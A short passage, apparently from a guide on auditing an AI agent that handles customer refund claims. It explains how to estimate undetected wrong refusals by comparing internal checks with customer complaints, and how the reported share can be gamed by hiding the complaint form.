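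The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the cases that nobody found. The checks caught ten of the 25 cases that customers reported, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all cases, the 40 they found imply about 100 in total:

estimated total = (found by checks × found by customers) / found by both = (40 × 25) / 10 = 100

Both routes would then have missed about 45 wrong refusals. The estimate assumes the two routes are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, the true total is higher. The method also works only for harm that victims can notice, so it wouldn't help with overpayments, which few customers complain about.

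The share can fall even if the agent's decisions have not improved. For example, if the retailer hides its complaint form and only three cases reach it through customers alone, the share drops from 27% to 7% (3 of 43). Internal audit should therefore calculate the measures, and each year the insurer should recalculate one of them from the original records, without saying beforehand which one.
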